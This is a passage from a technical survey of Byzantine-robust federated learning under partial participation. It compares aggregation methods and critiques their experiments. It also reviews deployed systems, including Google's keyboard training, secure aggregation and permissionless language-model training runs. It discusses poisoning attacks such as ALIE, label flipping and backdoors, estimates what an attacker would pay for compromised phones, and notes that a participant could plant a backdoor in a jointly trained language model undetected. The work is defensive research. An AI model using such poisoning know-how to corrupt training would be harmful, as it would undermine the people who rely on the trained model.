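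DeMoA is attractive when Byzantine workers report more often than honest ones. In the earlier example, where attackers were 10% of all workers but 53% of those present, they would still account for only 10% of the stored vectors. But the theorem does not cover this case because it assumes equal participation. An attacker could also target the stored vectors, for example by reporting just before many honest workers go offline. The theorem covers any such attack within its conditions, but Otsuka and colleagues have not tested any.

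### Whether old updates are worth keeping

Allouah and colleagues left momentum out of FedRo because workers report too rarely, and they describe the remaining noise floor as an open problem for federated learning. Otsuka and colleagues remove that floor using updates that Allouah and colleagues consider impractical to use.

Which side is right depends mainly on how many times each worker reports over the whole run, which averages $pT$. The table assumes 3,000 rounds.

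| Setting | Reports per worker | Average wait between reports |
|---|---|---|
| 25 machines, 10% participation | 300 | 10 rounds |
| 10,000 devices, 300 per round | 90 | 33 rounds |
| A million phones, 300 per round | 0.9 | 3,333 rounds |

Allouah and colleagues are right in the case of the million phones, and DeMoA's theorem supports them. The theorem's error terms shrink as $pT$ grows, but here $pT$ never reaches 1. The server would also have to start by contacting all million phones in a single round, and most of the stored vectors would then describe the untrained model for the rest of the run.

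The objection is weak with 25 machines, since each one supplies hundreds of gradients. FedRo also suits this setting poorly, because a server that samples two or three machines per round will often get a corrupt majority, and it would have to sample most of the machines to avoid that.

The 10,000 devices are a harder case because DeMoA's step size limit falls to about $0.003/L$, even though ninety reports per device are enough to average out much of the noise. Whether a limit this small is acceptable depends on how quickly the gradients change as the model moves.

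Old updates can be used to average out noise, as momentum does, or to keep Byzantine workers in the minority. Allouah and colleagues object only to the first use, which requires many gradients from the same worker. The second requires only one reasonably recent vector from each worker, so a cache could help even where momentum would not.

For large populations of phones, randomly sampling a few hundred per round is still the practical choice, as long as the server controls the sampling. Local steps then reduce the noise, but the impossibility result still applies to the noise that remains.

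### Scoring updates on trusted data

A server with some reliable data of its own can test updates directly, without relying on an honest majority. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Bant*, give the server a small trial dataset of $N$ examples. When a gradient $g_i$ arrives, the server calculates how much a step along it would lower the loss $\hat f$ on those examples:

$$\theta_i = \hat f(x) - \hat f(x - \gamma g_i).$$

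Gradients with a negative score have no influence in that round. Each of the others gets a weight proportional to its score, blended with its worker's weights from earlier rounds. The blending keeps an honest worker from losing all its weight because of one noisy gradient.

This method works in the five-worker example, where three attackers sent −9 and two honest workers sent 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose the model is at 0, the trial loss is $(x-1)^2/2$ and the step size is 0.1. Steps along the honest updates lower the trial loss from 0.5 to 0.41 and 0.40, while a step along −9 raises it to 1.8. If no weights carry over from earlier rounds, the honest workers receive 45% and 55% of the weight, and the model moves by 0.10 in the right direction, whereas the median of the five updates, −9, would move it in the wrong direction.

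Earlier methods used trusted data similarly. Zeno, for example, scores updates with a small validation set, but its performance depends on the assumed number of Byzantine workers. Molodtsov and colleagues report an error in its convergence proof, which treats the new model as independent of the validation examples used to choose it. Their own bound includes a separate term for the trial set's limited size.

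Bant's guarantee needs only one honest worker per round, and the Byzantine workers may change from round to round. The impossibility results for changing attackers do not apply because the server does not depend on the workers' messages alone. Molodtsov and colleagues extend the method to partial participation by scoring only the workers that report. The bound then depends on the smallest number of honest workers in any round. When ten workers are sampled from 100, of which 20 are Byzantine, the chance that a round has no honest worker is about one in 94 million.

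The assumption about the data is much stricter. Every honest worker's gradient must satisfy

$$\|\nabla F_i(x) - \nabla F(x)\|^2 \le \zeta_{\max}^2 + B_{\max}^2\|\nabla F(x)\|^2,$$

with $B_{\max}^2$ at most 1/12. The heterogeneity conditions for the other methods limit only the average over honest workers. The regression example with gradients $\theta$ and 0, for instance, has $B_{\max}^2 = 1$, twelve times the limit.

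For convex losses, the average squared gradient then approaches a floor of at most

$$3\zeta_{\max}^2 + 4\varepsilon_N,$$

apart from a noise term that smaller steps reduce. The error $\varepsilon_N$ from the trial set's limited size falls roughly as $1/N$. The floor does not depend on the Byzantine share, which is good news if most workers are Byzantine. If only 1% are, a trimmed mean over all workers has a much lower floor, because its error shrinks with their number.

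A variant called AutoBant chooses the weights that minimise the trial loss after the combined step. Its guarantee also covers non-convex losses if the server solves this smaller optimisation problem accurately. The usual solver never sets a weight exactly to zero, so Byzantine workers keep a little influence.

The trial set can be small. Molodtsov and colleagues use 500 images in one experiment and 100 public heart recordings in another, where they check updates from five hospitals. But the server must evaluate the model on the whole set once for every update it receives, and the set must resemble the workers' data. If the set lacks a rare condition that only one hospital treats, that hospital's honest updates may score badly. The trial loss also doesn't measure how the model behaves on inputs unlike the trial examples, so an attacker can make the model worse on those inputs without reducing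 the weight its updates receive.

### What each method requires

In the table, $b$ is the number of Byzantine workers in the whole system, and the last column gives the order of the error that more rounds cannot remove.

| Method | Protection in a corrupt-majority round | What the server keeps between rounds | Stable identities | Other main requirements | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
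| FedRo | None, so samples must be large enough to avoid such rounds | The model | No | Uniform sampling and a bound on $b$ | $\kappa(\sigma^2/K + \zeta^2)$ |
| Worker momentum | None, but such rounds cannot occur if everyone reports | The model | Yes | Every worker reports in every round | $\kappa\zeta^2$ |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP | Clipping radius tied to the last step | The model and one gradient estimate | No | Occasional full gradients from more than $2b$ workers | $c\,\delta\zeta^2/p_{\text{big}}$ |
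| DeMoA | Stored vectors of absent workers | The model and one vector per worker | Yes | Everyone reports once at the start, then equally often | $c\,\delta\zeta^2$ |
| Bant | Loss on trusted data | The model, the trial data and one weight per worker | Yes, to carry weights over | One honest report per round and similar data on all honest workers | $\zeta_{\max}^2 + \varepsilon_N$ |

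## What experiments with simulated attackers show

Researchers usually test these methods by simulating all the workers on a few graphics processors. They divide a public dataset among 20 to 200 workers, make a fixed share of them Byzantine and train a small model, most often an image classifier. They usually measure its accuracy on images that no worker trained on.

In each run, the Byzantine workers follow one standard attack. Sign-flipping workers reverse their updates, and label-flipping workers compute honest updates from wrongly labelled data. In inner-product manipulation, attackers send a vector that points against the honest average. ALIE attackers hide a small shift in the noise, as described earlier. Mimic attackers all copy one honest worker, so its data count several times.

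| Method | Data | Workers | Byzantine | Reports per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRo | FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 150 | 15 or 30 | 1 to 56 |
| FedRo | CIFAR-10 (photos in ten classes) | 150 | 15 | 29 |
| DeMoA | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25 | 5 | about 12 |
| DeMoA | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP | a9a (census records) | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, momentum version | MNIST | 20 | 5 | 4 |

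### The sample size at which FedRo fails

Allouah and colleagues trained a network with about 2.4 million parameters on FEMNIST for 500 rounds, with 30 Byzantine workers among 150. The server sampled a fixed number of workers each round, and they tried twelve such numbers between 1 and 56. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing and then a trimmed mean that kept only two or three values per parameter. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than about 30 workers.

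The formula for the convergence threshold gives 57 workers for this setting. The converse lemma, which identifies samples that are certainly too small, rules out only samples of one, two or three workers. It does not cover samples of 4 to 29, although Allouah and colleagues present the failures with fewer than 30 workers as confirmation of it.

The observed threshold depends heavily on how the simulation treats a bad round, in which the number of Byzantine reports exceeds the trim count. In those rounds, the simulation set every parameter of the model to zero. In all other rounds, the attackers flipped signs. An attacker with full knowledge could force such a reset, so it is a legitimate worst case. But a network of this type cannot recover from it, and a single bad round in 500 ruins the run. When all weights are zero, no signal passes through the hidden layers and their weights receive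 no gradient. Only the biases of the output layer can still change, so the model gives the same answer for every image.

This means that the experiment mostly measures whether a bad round occurs, and the hypergeometric formula already predicts that:

| Workers sampled | Trim count | Chance of at least one reset in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | nearly 100% |
| 16 | 7 | 88% |
| 21 | 9 | 61% |
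| 26 | 12 | 6% |
| 31 | 14 | 2% |
| 36 | 17 | 0.1% |

The risk falls steeply between 21 and 26 workers, slightly below the observed threshold. Resets alone do not explain a failure at 26 workers, since only one run in 16 should contain a reset. The failure may be due to chance, and the heavy trimming may also have contributed.

Most of the gap between 30 and 57 comes from approximations in the formula. For 99% confidence, the exact calculation gives 39 workers if the population is very large. It gives 29 if there are only 150 workers, because each Byzantine worker in the sample leaves noticeably fewer Byzantine workers to draw. The experiment therefore fits the theory's explanation of why small samples fail, but a server that used the formula would contact about twice as many workers as necessary.

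Allouah and colleagues also ran FedRo at its recommended sample sizes with 15 Byzantine workers. The server sampled 26 workers for FEMNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10, and the attackers used sign flipping, inner-product manipulation, ALIE and mimicry. With a trim count of 11, fewer than one FEMNIST run in ten thousand should contain a round with too many Byzantine reports. These runs therefore test how well the aggregator handles a Byzantine minority, not what happens when a round exceeds the limit. The CIFAR-10 runs are easier still, because all workers draw their images from the same distribution.

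Allouah and colleagues also tested the effect of local steps on FEMNIST, under harder conditions. The server again sampled 26 workers, but 30 of the 150 were Byzantine, so the sample was less than half the size that the formula requires. If the trim count was still 11, about 31% of such runs would include a round with more than 11 Byzantine workers in the sample. The attackers used the same four attacks, and accuracy against the stronger ones rose as the number of local steps increased from 5 to 35.

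The improvement from more local steps agrees with the convergence theorem, in which additional steps average out gradient noise and make malicious updates harder to disguise. Each worker's step size was one divided by the number of local steps, so taking more steps did not simply move the model further per round. But 35 steps require seven times as many gradient computations as five, and the experiment does not show whether larger batches would have helped as much.

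### DeMoA with two or three reports per round

Otsuka and colleagues test much smaller samples of workers. They train ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Five of the 25 workers are Byzantine, and each worker reports with probability 10%.

They compare DeMoA with three other methods: ordinary federated averaging (FedAvg), FedCM, which adds worker momentum, and the momentum version of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. In the main comparison, all four use centered clipping as the aggregator. The results are accuracy curves without final figures, so they mainly establish the order of the methods:

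| Method | Result on CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|
| DeMoA | Highest final accuracy in most settings |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, momentum version | Mostly stable but less accurate; erratic when workers' data differ, with some complete failures |
| FedAvg with centered clipping | Collapses in the first epoch |
| FedCM with centered clipping | Collapses in the first epoch |

The two collapses are unsurprising. About a fifth of rounds have a corrupt majority, so the first such round comes almost immediately. FedAvg with a robust aggregator is essentially FedRo with one local step, and FedRo's rule would require sampling all 25 workers here. The result confirms Allouah and colleagues' warning about small samples, but it isn't evidence against FedRo at the sample sizes they recommend.

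A more informative comparison would have been with a server that contacts all 25 workers every tenth round and does nothing in between. It would use the same number of messages as 10% participation and would never face a corrupt majority. By DeMoA's theorem, the two approaches should need about the same total number of reports. However, the alternative requires all workers to be available at once, so DeMoA should have an advantage when they are not.

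On MNIST, half of the workers report in a typical round, and FedAvg and FedCM collapse by the fourth epoch. Their curves stop at the first round with a Byzantine majority, so they do not show how much damage the attacks did afterwards. At this participation rate, only about one round in 490 has at least as many Byzantine as honest reports, so more than half of 300-round runs would contain no such round. Three random seeds are too few to estimate how often the simpler methods would fail.

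When Otsuka and colleagues repeated the tests with Krum, the median and the geometric median, DeMoA did poorly with some of them. They attribute this to settings beyond the aggregator's breakdown point. Krum may be past its breakdown point when the workers' data differ, because the server then averages the stored vectors in pairs before applying Krum. The five Byzantine workers can contaminate five of the 13 resulting vectors, or 38%. Karimireddy and colleagues require the contaminated share to be less than a quarter for Krum.

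Otsuka and colleagues also compared the methods without attackers, using 20 honest workers, 50% participation and a plain mean. DeMoA still did best, FedCM performed about as well as FedAvg, and the momentum version of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP did worst. Otsuka and colleagues attribute DeMoA's lead to its correction for randomly timed updates and its use of data from absent workers.

Ordinary averaging may account for part of DeMoA's lead. All the momentum methods used $\alpha = 0.9$. If FedCM follows the same convention as DeMoA, a worker keeps only 10% of its old momentum at each update, which removes little noise. DeMoA shrinks its stored vectors more slowly and averages 20 of them instead of about ten. Under that assumption, the gradient noise in its aggregate has roughly a third of the variance of FedCM's. A comparison with a smaller $\alpha$ for FedCM would show how much of the gain comes from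 the new method.

### Whether clipping reduces accuracy

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* first tests clipping on a simple problem, logistic regression on census records. All 20 workers can access the full dataset, and four report per round. The five Byzantine workers behave honestly except in the 3.2% of rounds when they form a majority of the four. In those rounds, they push the model back towards its starting point.

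Training made no progress without clipping, but with it the error shrank by a roughly constant factor per round towards the exact solution. Training succeeded with clipping multipliers of 0.1, 1 and 10, though at different speeds. For the same amount of computation, sampling four workers led to faster progress than using all 20.

The test isolates the effect of corrupt-majority rounds well, but it barely tests the aggregator. The server averages the four reports in pairs and takes the median of the two averages, which equals the mean of all four reports. A single attacker could therefore shift the result in any round, up to the clipping limit, but the attackers in this test never try to do so.

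Malinovsky and colleagues then trained a neural network on MNIST with worker momentum and the heuristic clipping rule. They aggregated updates with the median and the geometric median, and tested four attacks: ALIE, label flipping, bit flipping and the same attack that pushes the model back to its starting point. Training with clipping did as well as or better than training without it, and no aggregator withstood the push-back attack without clipping.

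Otsuka and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about the same heuristic. In their test without attackers, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest loss throughout training, which they attribute to bias from clipping. They developed a rival method and tested only one participation rate, but they used a harder dataset and a larger network.

The two findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Malinovsky and colleagues compare clipped and unclipped versions of one method under attack, when clipping has an obvious benefit. Otsuka and colleagues compare the clipped version with other methods when there are no attackers, so their results show only the drawbacks of clipping.

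How much clipping hinders training also depends on the settings. In the heuristic, the clipping radius is $\lambda$ times the length of the last step, and that step is $\gamma$ times the previous aggregate. Each clipped difference can therefore be at most $\lambda\gamma$ times as long as the previous aggregate. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the limit is 1% of the previous aggregate's length, which restrains attackers but also makes the server slow to follow honest gradients. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the limit is 100%.

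Malinovsky and colleagues tried multipliers of 0.1, 1 and 10. Otsuka and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 for what they call a clipping radius. If Otsuka's group kept the radius fixed instead of scaling it with each step, they tested a somewhat different rule. Neither group tested the original Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the version with a convergence proof, on a neural network.

### How much the result depends on the attack

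The choice of attack can matter a lot even when corrupt workers cannot be the majority in any round, as a comparison with full participation shows. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) propose FedLAW, which learns a weight for each worker along with the model. They test it against ten robust baselines and plain averaging, with 200 workers that all report in every round.

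The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10 for the trimmed mean and the plain mean when the workers' data differ moderately. An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Trimmed mean, 20% Byzantine | Plain mean, 20% | Trimmed mean, 40% | Plain mean, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 71.7% | 67.6% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Inverse gradient | 67.2% | 10.0% | 42.4% | 10.0% |
| Backdoor | 73.1% | 72.9% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
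| Double (a combined attack) | 69.8% | 68.7% | 62.8% | 58.4% |
| ALIE | 69.0% | 73.5% | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Testing only one attack would give a misleading picture of the trimmed mean, which appears essential against the inverse-gradient attack but harmful against ALIE. The ALIE result matches the earlier example with ten attackers among 100 workers, in which the server trims only honest values. In that example, the attack shifts the trimmed mean by $0.125\sigma$ but would shift the plain mean by only $0.1\sigma$.

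FedLAW usually did better than both the plain mean and the trimmed mean. But under ALIE with 40% Byzantine workers, it reached 41.6% accuracy, about three points below the plain mean. With more uneven data, the same attack reduced the trimmed mean to 10%, while the plain mean reached 33%.

Test accuracy alone can't show whether a backdoor attack succeeded. The attack tries to make the model misclassify inputs that contain a chosen trigger while behaving normally on all others, so a model that scores 73% on ordinary test images may still contain the backdoor.

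### What the simulations leave out

A defence that survives known attacks may fail against a new one, so designers sometimes build an attack against their own method. Parsa and colleagues did this for FedLAW, which favours workers with low losses. In their test, 40% of workers sent nearly reversed updates and reported losses lower than their true ones. FedLAW still reduced these workers' weights to almost zero, after about 22 rounds without the false reports and 28 with the strongest ones. But Parsa and colleagues limited the false losses to one standard deviation below the honest average, arguing that a server could easily filter out much lower values, whereas a real attacker would look for whatever the server does not filter.

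The defenses in these experiments also use information that a real server would not have. FedRo sets its trim count from the actual number of Byzantine workers, and the version of Krum in the DeMoA experiments uses their exact share. Otsuka et al. and Malinovsky et al. try several step sizes and clipping settings and keep the best, but a real server cannot repeat a training run under attack until it finds good settings.

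Few repetitions make rare failures hard to detect. Both groups use three random seeds, and Parsa and colleagues run each test five times. If a method failed in one run in ten, three runs would show no failure 73% of the time. FedRo guarantees 99% reliability, and ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 runs without a failure.

The FEMNIST network and ResNet-18 both have more parameters than the Google keyboard model described earlier, so they are not especially small for federated learning. But they are thousands of times smaller than large language models, and none of these tests involves text. The tests also use very few workers, which favours DeMoA because its stored vectors depend on frequent reports.

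Most important for partial participation, the simulated Byzantine workers report exactly as often as honest ones. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server samples 31 workers uniformly from all 150 and trims 14 values at each end, so only 2% of runs would contain even one round with too many Byzantine reports. If all 30 Byzantine workers were always available but only 60 of the 120 honest ones were, and the server sampled 31 of these 90 with the same trimming, an average run would contain about 13 such rounds.

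## What is known about participation and attackers in deployed systems

The simulations gave every worker the same chance of reporting. Operators of real systems have published data showing that some phones are more likely to report than others, but they have published much less about attackers.

### Who takes part in training Google's keyboard

When Bonawitz and colleagues described Google's system in 2019, about 10 million devices were active each day across several applications, and up to 10,000 took part at the same time. In one population, 75% of training sessions ended with an accepted update and 2% were interrupted. In another 22%, the phone finished its work but the server rejected the update because it had already closed the round. Phones dropped out more often during the day, when people use them more.

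The phones that report by day also differ from those that report at night. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes training a search-suggestion model for users in the United States and Canada. Many of the devices that trained during the North American day were in or around India, where phones often keep the default American language setting. Others may have been older phones whose batteries needed charging by day. The model's loss rose during the day and fell at night. This is a problem for robust aggregation because attackers who are always available make up a larger share of the reports during the day, when honest updates are least typical.

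*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, from a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days with 6,500 devices per round. Of the 35.5 million devices available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. The server never sent a task to 20.5 million of them, and 6.5 million received at least one task but never finished any. Those that contributed sent a mean of 2.3 updates each, so worker momentum or DeMoA's stored vectors would have very little to average.

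Suppose the server had drawn each round's 6,500 devices uniformly from the 35.5 million. The hypergeometric formula then gives the trim count that keeps the chance of even one round with too many Byzantine reports below 1% for the whole run:

| Byzantine share | Byzantine devices | Average Byzantine reports per round | Trim count needed | κ of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,550 | 0.65 | 7 | 0.001 |
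| 0.1% | 35,500 | 6.5 | 21 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 355,000 | 65 | 104 | 0.017 |
| 10% | 3.55 million | 650 | about 760 | 0.15 |

With rounds this large, there is almost no risk that random sampling will select a Byzantine majority. By FedRo's threshold, that risk becomes a concern only when nearly 47% of all devices are Byzantine.

However, the server did not sample uniformly. Daly and colleagues note that it was more likely to pick devices that were available often or at unpopular times. Google limits how often a device may contribute, and in an English-language run the limit was once every six days. The same limit would have let a device take part seven times in the Japanese run, where the average available device took part 0.55 times. If attackers had used every opportunity and the server had always accepted them, 1% of the devices would have supplied 13% of the reports, and about 4% would have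 supplied half. The real advantage must be smaller, since the server had no task for most devices, but the table's first column understates what an attacker who keeps phones available could do.

### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that research on Byzantine attacks assumes far too many attackers. Studies often make 20% or more of the workers Byzantine, but for a keyboard with a billion installations, a quarter would be 250 million phones. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

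Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic ceiling at 0.01% of devices for attackers who manipulate updates, and at 0.1% for those who only feed bad data to a phone that otherwise runs the training software correctly. They argue mainly from cost. To send arbitrary updates, an attacker has to break into each phone. The attacker can buy phones for about $25 each and remove their protections, pay for access to an existing botnet, or build one by compromising a popular app. The malicious code must then evade malware scanners and stay compatible with a training app that changes often. The same access could instead earn money through bank fraud or ransomware. The ceilings come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

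They then simulated 1,000 to 34,000 workers, of whom 25 to 50 reported per round. With a plain mean, the model reached these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of workers have bad data | 0.01% manipulate updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With robust aggregators, attacks by 1% of workers reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm-bounding, which shortens every update above a fixed length and then averages all the updates, protected the model as well as more complex rules did.

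The results of Shejwalkar and colleagues support the simple defences much better than they support the researchers' conclusion that even the plain mean is highly robust in practice. The plain mean lost ten points on FEMNIST, and elsewhere the researchers call a loss of three to seven points significant for a commercial service.

Their percentages also look less reassuring for a single model. For a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. For the Japanese model, 0.01% is 3,550 phones, which would cost about $89,000, excluding the cost of engineers. They also assume that honest and compromised devices drop out at the same rate, which would leave the attackers' share of participants unchanged. Google's figures on who contributes make this assumption doubtful.

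Fake identities would make an attack even cheaper. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already dealt with them, and say that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its security checks before it deploys federated learning. But Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that attestation, Google's check that devices and apps are genuine, does not stop a "content farm", where people use genuine phones to steer the model. Those phones would pass the check because their hardware and software are genuine.

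Compromises can also be correlated. If an attacker slips malicious code into a popular app, the Byzantine share may jump from almost zero to a high level within days, so the typical share is of little use for estimating the share in the worst month. The affected phones may also be concentrated in one country and therefore report at similar hours. But Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone who could reach a double-digit percentage, such as an insider at the app's maker, could probably control the training server as well. That is plausible for an insider at the company that runs the training, but less so for one at an outside firm whose code many apps include.

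Finally, their experiments cover only attacks that lower accuracy on all inputs, so the results do not show how many phones it would take to plant a backdoor. They chose these attacks because such attacks affect every user and can go unnoticed for a long time.

The best guess for phones with working attestation is still that the attacker share is very small. But with 6,500 reports per round, the server would not need to rely on that guess. If it trimmed 104 values at each end, it could tolerate an attacker share of 1%, a hundred times the ceiling for manipulated updates, with a κ of only 0.017 for the trimmed mean.

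### Secure aggregation hides what a trimmed mean needs

The main obstacle to such trimming is privacy. An individual update can reveal a lot about a person's data, so Google developed *secure aggregation*, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Bonawitz and colleagues describe four exchanges between the phones and the server. In the first two, the phones set up shared secrets. In the third, each phone uploads its masked update. In the fourth, the remaining phones reveal enough of the secrets for the server to unmask the total. The protocol still works if some phones drop out.

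In the earlier five-worker example, the server would receive only the sum of the updates, −5. It could calculate the mean, −1, but it could not sort the individual updates or trim the −9 that caused that mean.

Google's 2019 design allows a partial solution. The server's computation grows with the square of the number of phones, which limits secure aggregation to hundreds of phones at a time. Google therefore split larger rounds into groups and added up the group sums without encryption. A server could average each group and trim the averages, much as bucketing does. With 6,500 phones in 65 groups of 100, a Byzantine share of 0.1% would contaminate about six groups, which trimming could handle. A share of 1% would contaminate about 41, and no trim count would be enough. The limit is near 0.7%, so this approach is safe only if Shejwalkar and colleagues are roughly right about how rare attackers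 are.

A more ambitious approach computes a robust aggregate without revealing any updates. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) does this for the median in a network without a central server. The participants find the median by repeatedly answering whether their value is at or below a given number. With the values −9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, one participant answers yes for 0 and three answer yes for 1, so the median lies between 0 and 1. Each further question halves that interval until it is narrow enough.

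Each participant splits its answer into secret shares and sends them to a small, randomly chosen committee. The committee checks that the hidden answer is 0 or 1, so a Byzantine participant can change the count by at most one. Committees add up their counts and pass them up a tree to a final committee, which adds random noise for privacy and reveals only the noisy total. The protocol tolerates up to a quarter of the network being Byzantine.

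Touat and colleagues calculate that with 10% Byzantine participants, the busiest participant must send and receive up to 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000, and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. These figures are for ten questions about a single parameter. Communication grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so with Google's 2019 keyboard model that participant would have to transfer about 550 petabytes per round even in the smaller network. Communication also depends strongly on the Byzantine share, because more attackers require larger committees. For a million participants, the busiest participant's total falls to 146 gigabytes at 5% and rises to 3.09 petabytes at 20%. The closest rival design requires up to 722 times as much communication.

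The median is also less accurate than a trimmed mean in some settings. Touat and colleagues tested both on MNIST with 100 participants, 25 of them Byzantine, under inner-product manipulation. Both reached 93% accuracy with moderately uneven data, but with very uneven data the median reached 18% and the trimmed mean 47%. They chose the median because an ordinary trimmed mean requires sorting hidden values, which is even harder.

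*PRoVeFL* (2026) computes a trimmed mean on encrypted updates. To sort the updates, its servers decrypt the difference between every pair, multiplied by a secret factor. For 6,500 phones, there are about 42 million ordered pairs for each parameter. The decrypted values also reveal the relative sizes of the differences, so the method hides less than secure aggregation does. *Armadillo* (2025) does not sort updates. It extends secure aggregation with checks on each hidden input. If the check sets a maximum length, this is a form of norm-bounding.

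Google has since changed its system, which largely removes the conflict. Daly and colleagues describe the new system, in which phones upload encrypted training examples instead of computing updates. A key service releases the decryption keys only to programs that Google has listed in a public log, and these programs run on server processors that can prove which code they are running. For the Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. It used all of them and spread them evenly over the rounds, so a phone that is always plugged in no longer counts for more than others.

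A hijacked phone can now submit bad examples but cannot choose its update freely, and bad examples did less harm than freely chosen updates in the experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues. The server program also has access to each person's contribution, so it could compute a trimmed mean without showing any contribution to anyone. Daly and colleagues describe adding privacy noise rather than trimming, and a trimmed mean would need its own privacy analysis. The largest model they have trained this way has 10 million parameters, and the security depends on processors with known weaknesses.

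### Language models trained by strangers

Some groups train language models on machines scattered across the internet. These runs have far fewer participants than Google's, and each participant has much more influence. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, admitted only approved participants. More recent runs let anyone join:

| Run | Parameters | Who could join | Reported participation |
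|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | Up to 14 nodes at once |
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | Anyone | 15 updates used per round |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone | At least 70 identities in total; 16.9 updates used per round on average |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Anyone | 330 contributor nodes over 40 days |

Participants in the Templar-1B and Covenant-72B training runs were paid in cryptocurrency tokens, and a system called Gauntlet chose which of their updates to use. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes this system. A *validator*, whose operator has put tokens at risk as a deposit, checks that updates arrive on time, have the right format and come from a worker whose copy of the model is nearly up to date. It then picks a few workers at random and measures how much each one's update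 lowers the loss on a sample of training data. Single measurements are noisy, so the validator combines them over many rounds into a ranking. Only the top-ranked workers' updates enter the model.

Gauntlet must also detect workers who copy someone else's update or register several times and send the same one. The validator gives each worker its own training data for the round and tests whether the worker's update improves the model more on those data than on other data. Honest updates usually show this advantage, which copied updates should lack.

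This resembles Bant's scoring on trusted data, but Gauntlet tests only some of the updates it uses. In Templar-1B, validators compared five workers per round while the model took in 15 updates. If one validator was responsible for testing all 15 workers, at least ten updates per round were accepted because of their workers' past scores. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a worker with a good score could send one very harmful update before its rank falls, and that the tests may miss some malicious behaviour. To limit the damage, they scaled all updates to the same length, so each had one fifteenth of the weight. They report that this greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine workers in practice, but do not say how many there were or what they did.

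The Covenant-72B run was much larger. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and could come and go freely. On average, 24.4 workers submitted an update in each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates; its limit was 20 per round. It therefore left out about 31% of submissions. Some failed a check, were of low quality or looked like copies. Others may have exceeded the limit, and the averages do not separate these cases. At one point, participation was so low that the team had to extend the training schedule.

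Lidin and colleagues call the 70 identities a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one person can also hold several identities, a possibility Gauntlet is designed to defend against, so there could be fewer than 70 independent participants.

The validator selects workers by score, so the hypergeometric formula does not apply here. An attacker would need nine well-ranked identities to supply a majority of 17 updates. If each identity did the expected work, the attacker would need 72 B200 chips, which are expensive but within reach of many companies. Gauntlet averages the rescaled updates without trimming, so a smaller group would also have influence in proportion to its size. The validator has even more influence, because in Templar-1B the validator with the largest deposit decided which workers' updates counted. If dishonest,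 it could have chosen them all.

*Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which ran mostly on consumer graphics cards and split the model across machines. Each machine computes some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. A faulty machine can therefore corrupt a calculation before there is a complete update to compare with others, and a trimmed mean at the end of the round may come too late to isolate that machine.

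The misbehaviour these reports mention is mostly the kind that payment encourages, such as copying. Workers do this to raise their scores, and the tests check for it. An attacker who planted a backdoor while also lowering the loss would score well, collect tokens and leave no sign of an attack in the records. Covenant-72B's benchmark results, which are close to those of Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, do not rule out such an attack.

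Operators also decide what to publish. Most of the Covenant-72B team works for Covenant AI, which has an interest in showing that open training works, and it might never have published a paper about a run that attackers had ruined.

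## What a subset of updates can prove about a run

Anyone who checks a training run from a subset of its updates needs to know why the other updates are missing. If they are missing because some workers never reported, the subset contains every update that entered the model. But if an operator shows an auditor only 100 of 1,000 updates, the other 900 also shaped the model, and the auditor knows nothing about them.

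Robust aggregation deals with absent workers and limits the harm from bad updates among those the server receives, but it gives an auditor no information about updates that the server used and the auditor never saw. Suppose ten workers reported and an auditor sees seven of the updates. If the server really trimmed three values at each end, the auditor can treat the three hidden updates as Byzantine and still bound the result. But the auditor is relying on the server's claim that it trimmed. If the server secretly took a plain mean, the hidden updates could have moved the model anywhere.

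### Why honest and dishonest updates can look the same

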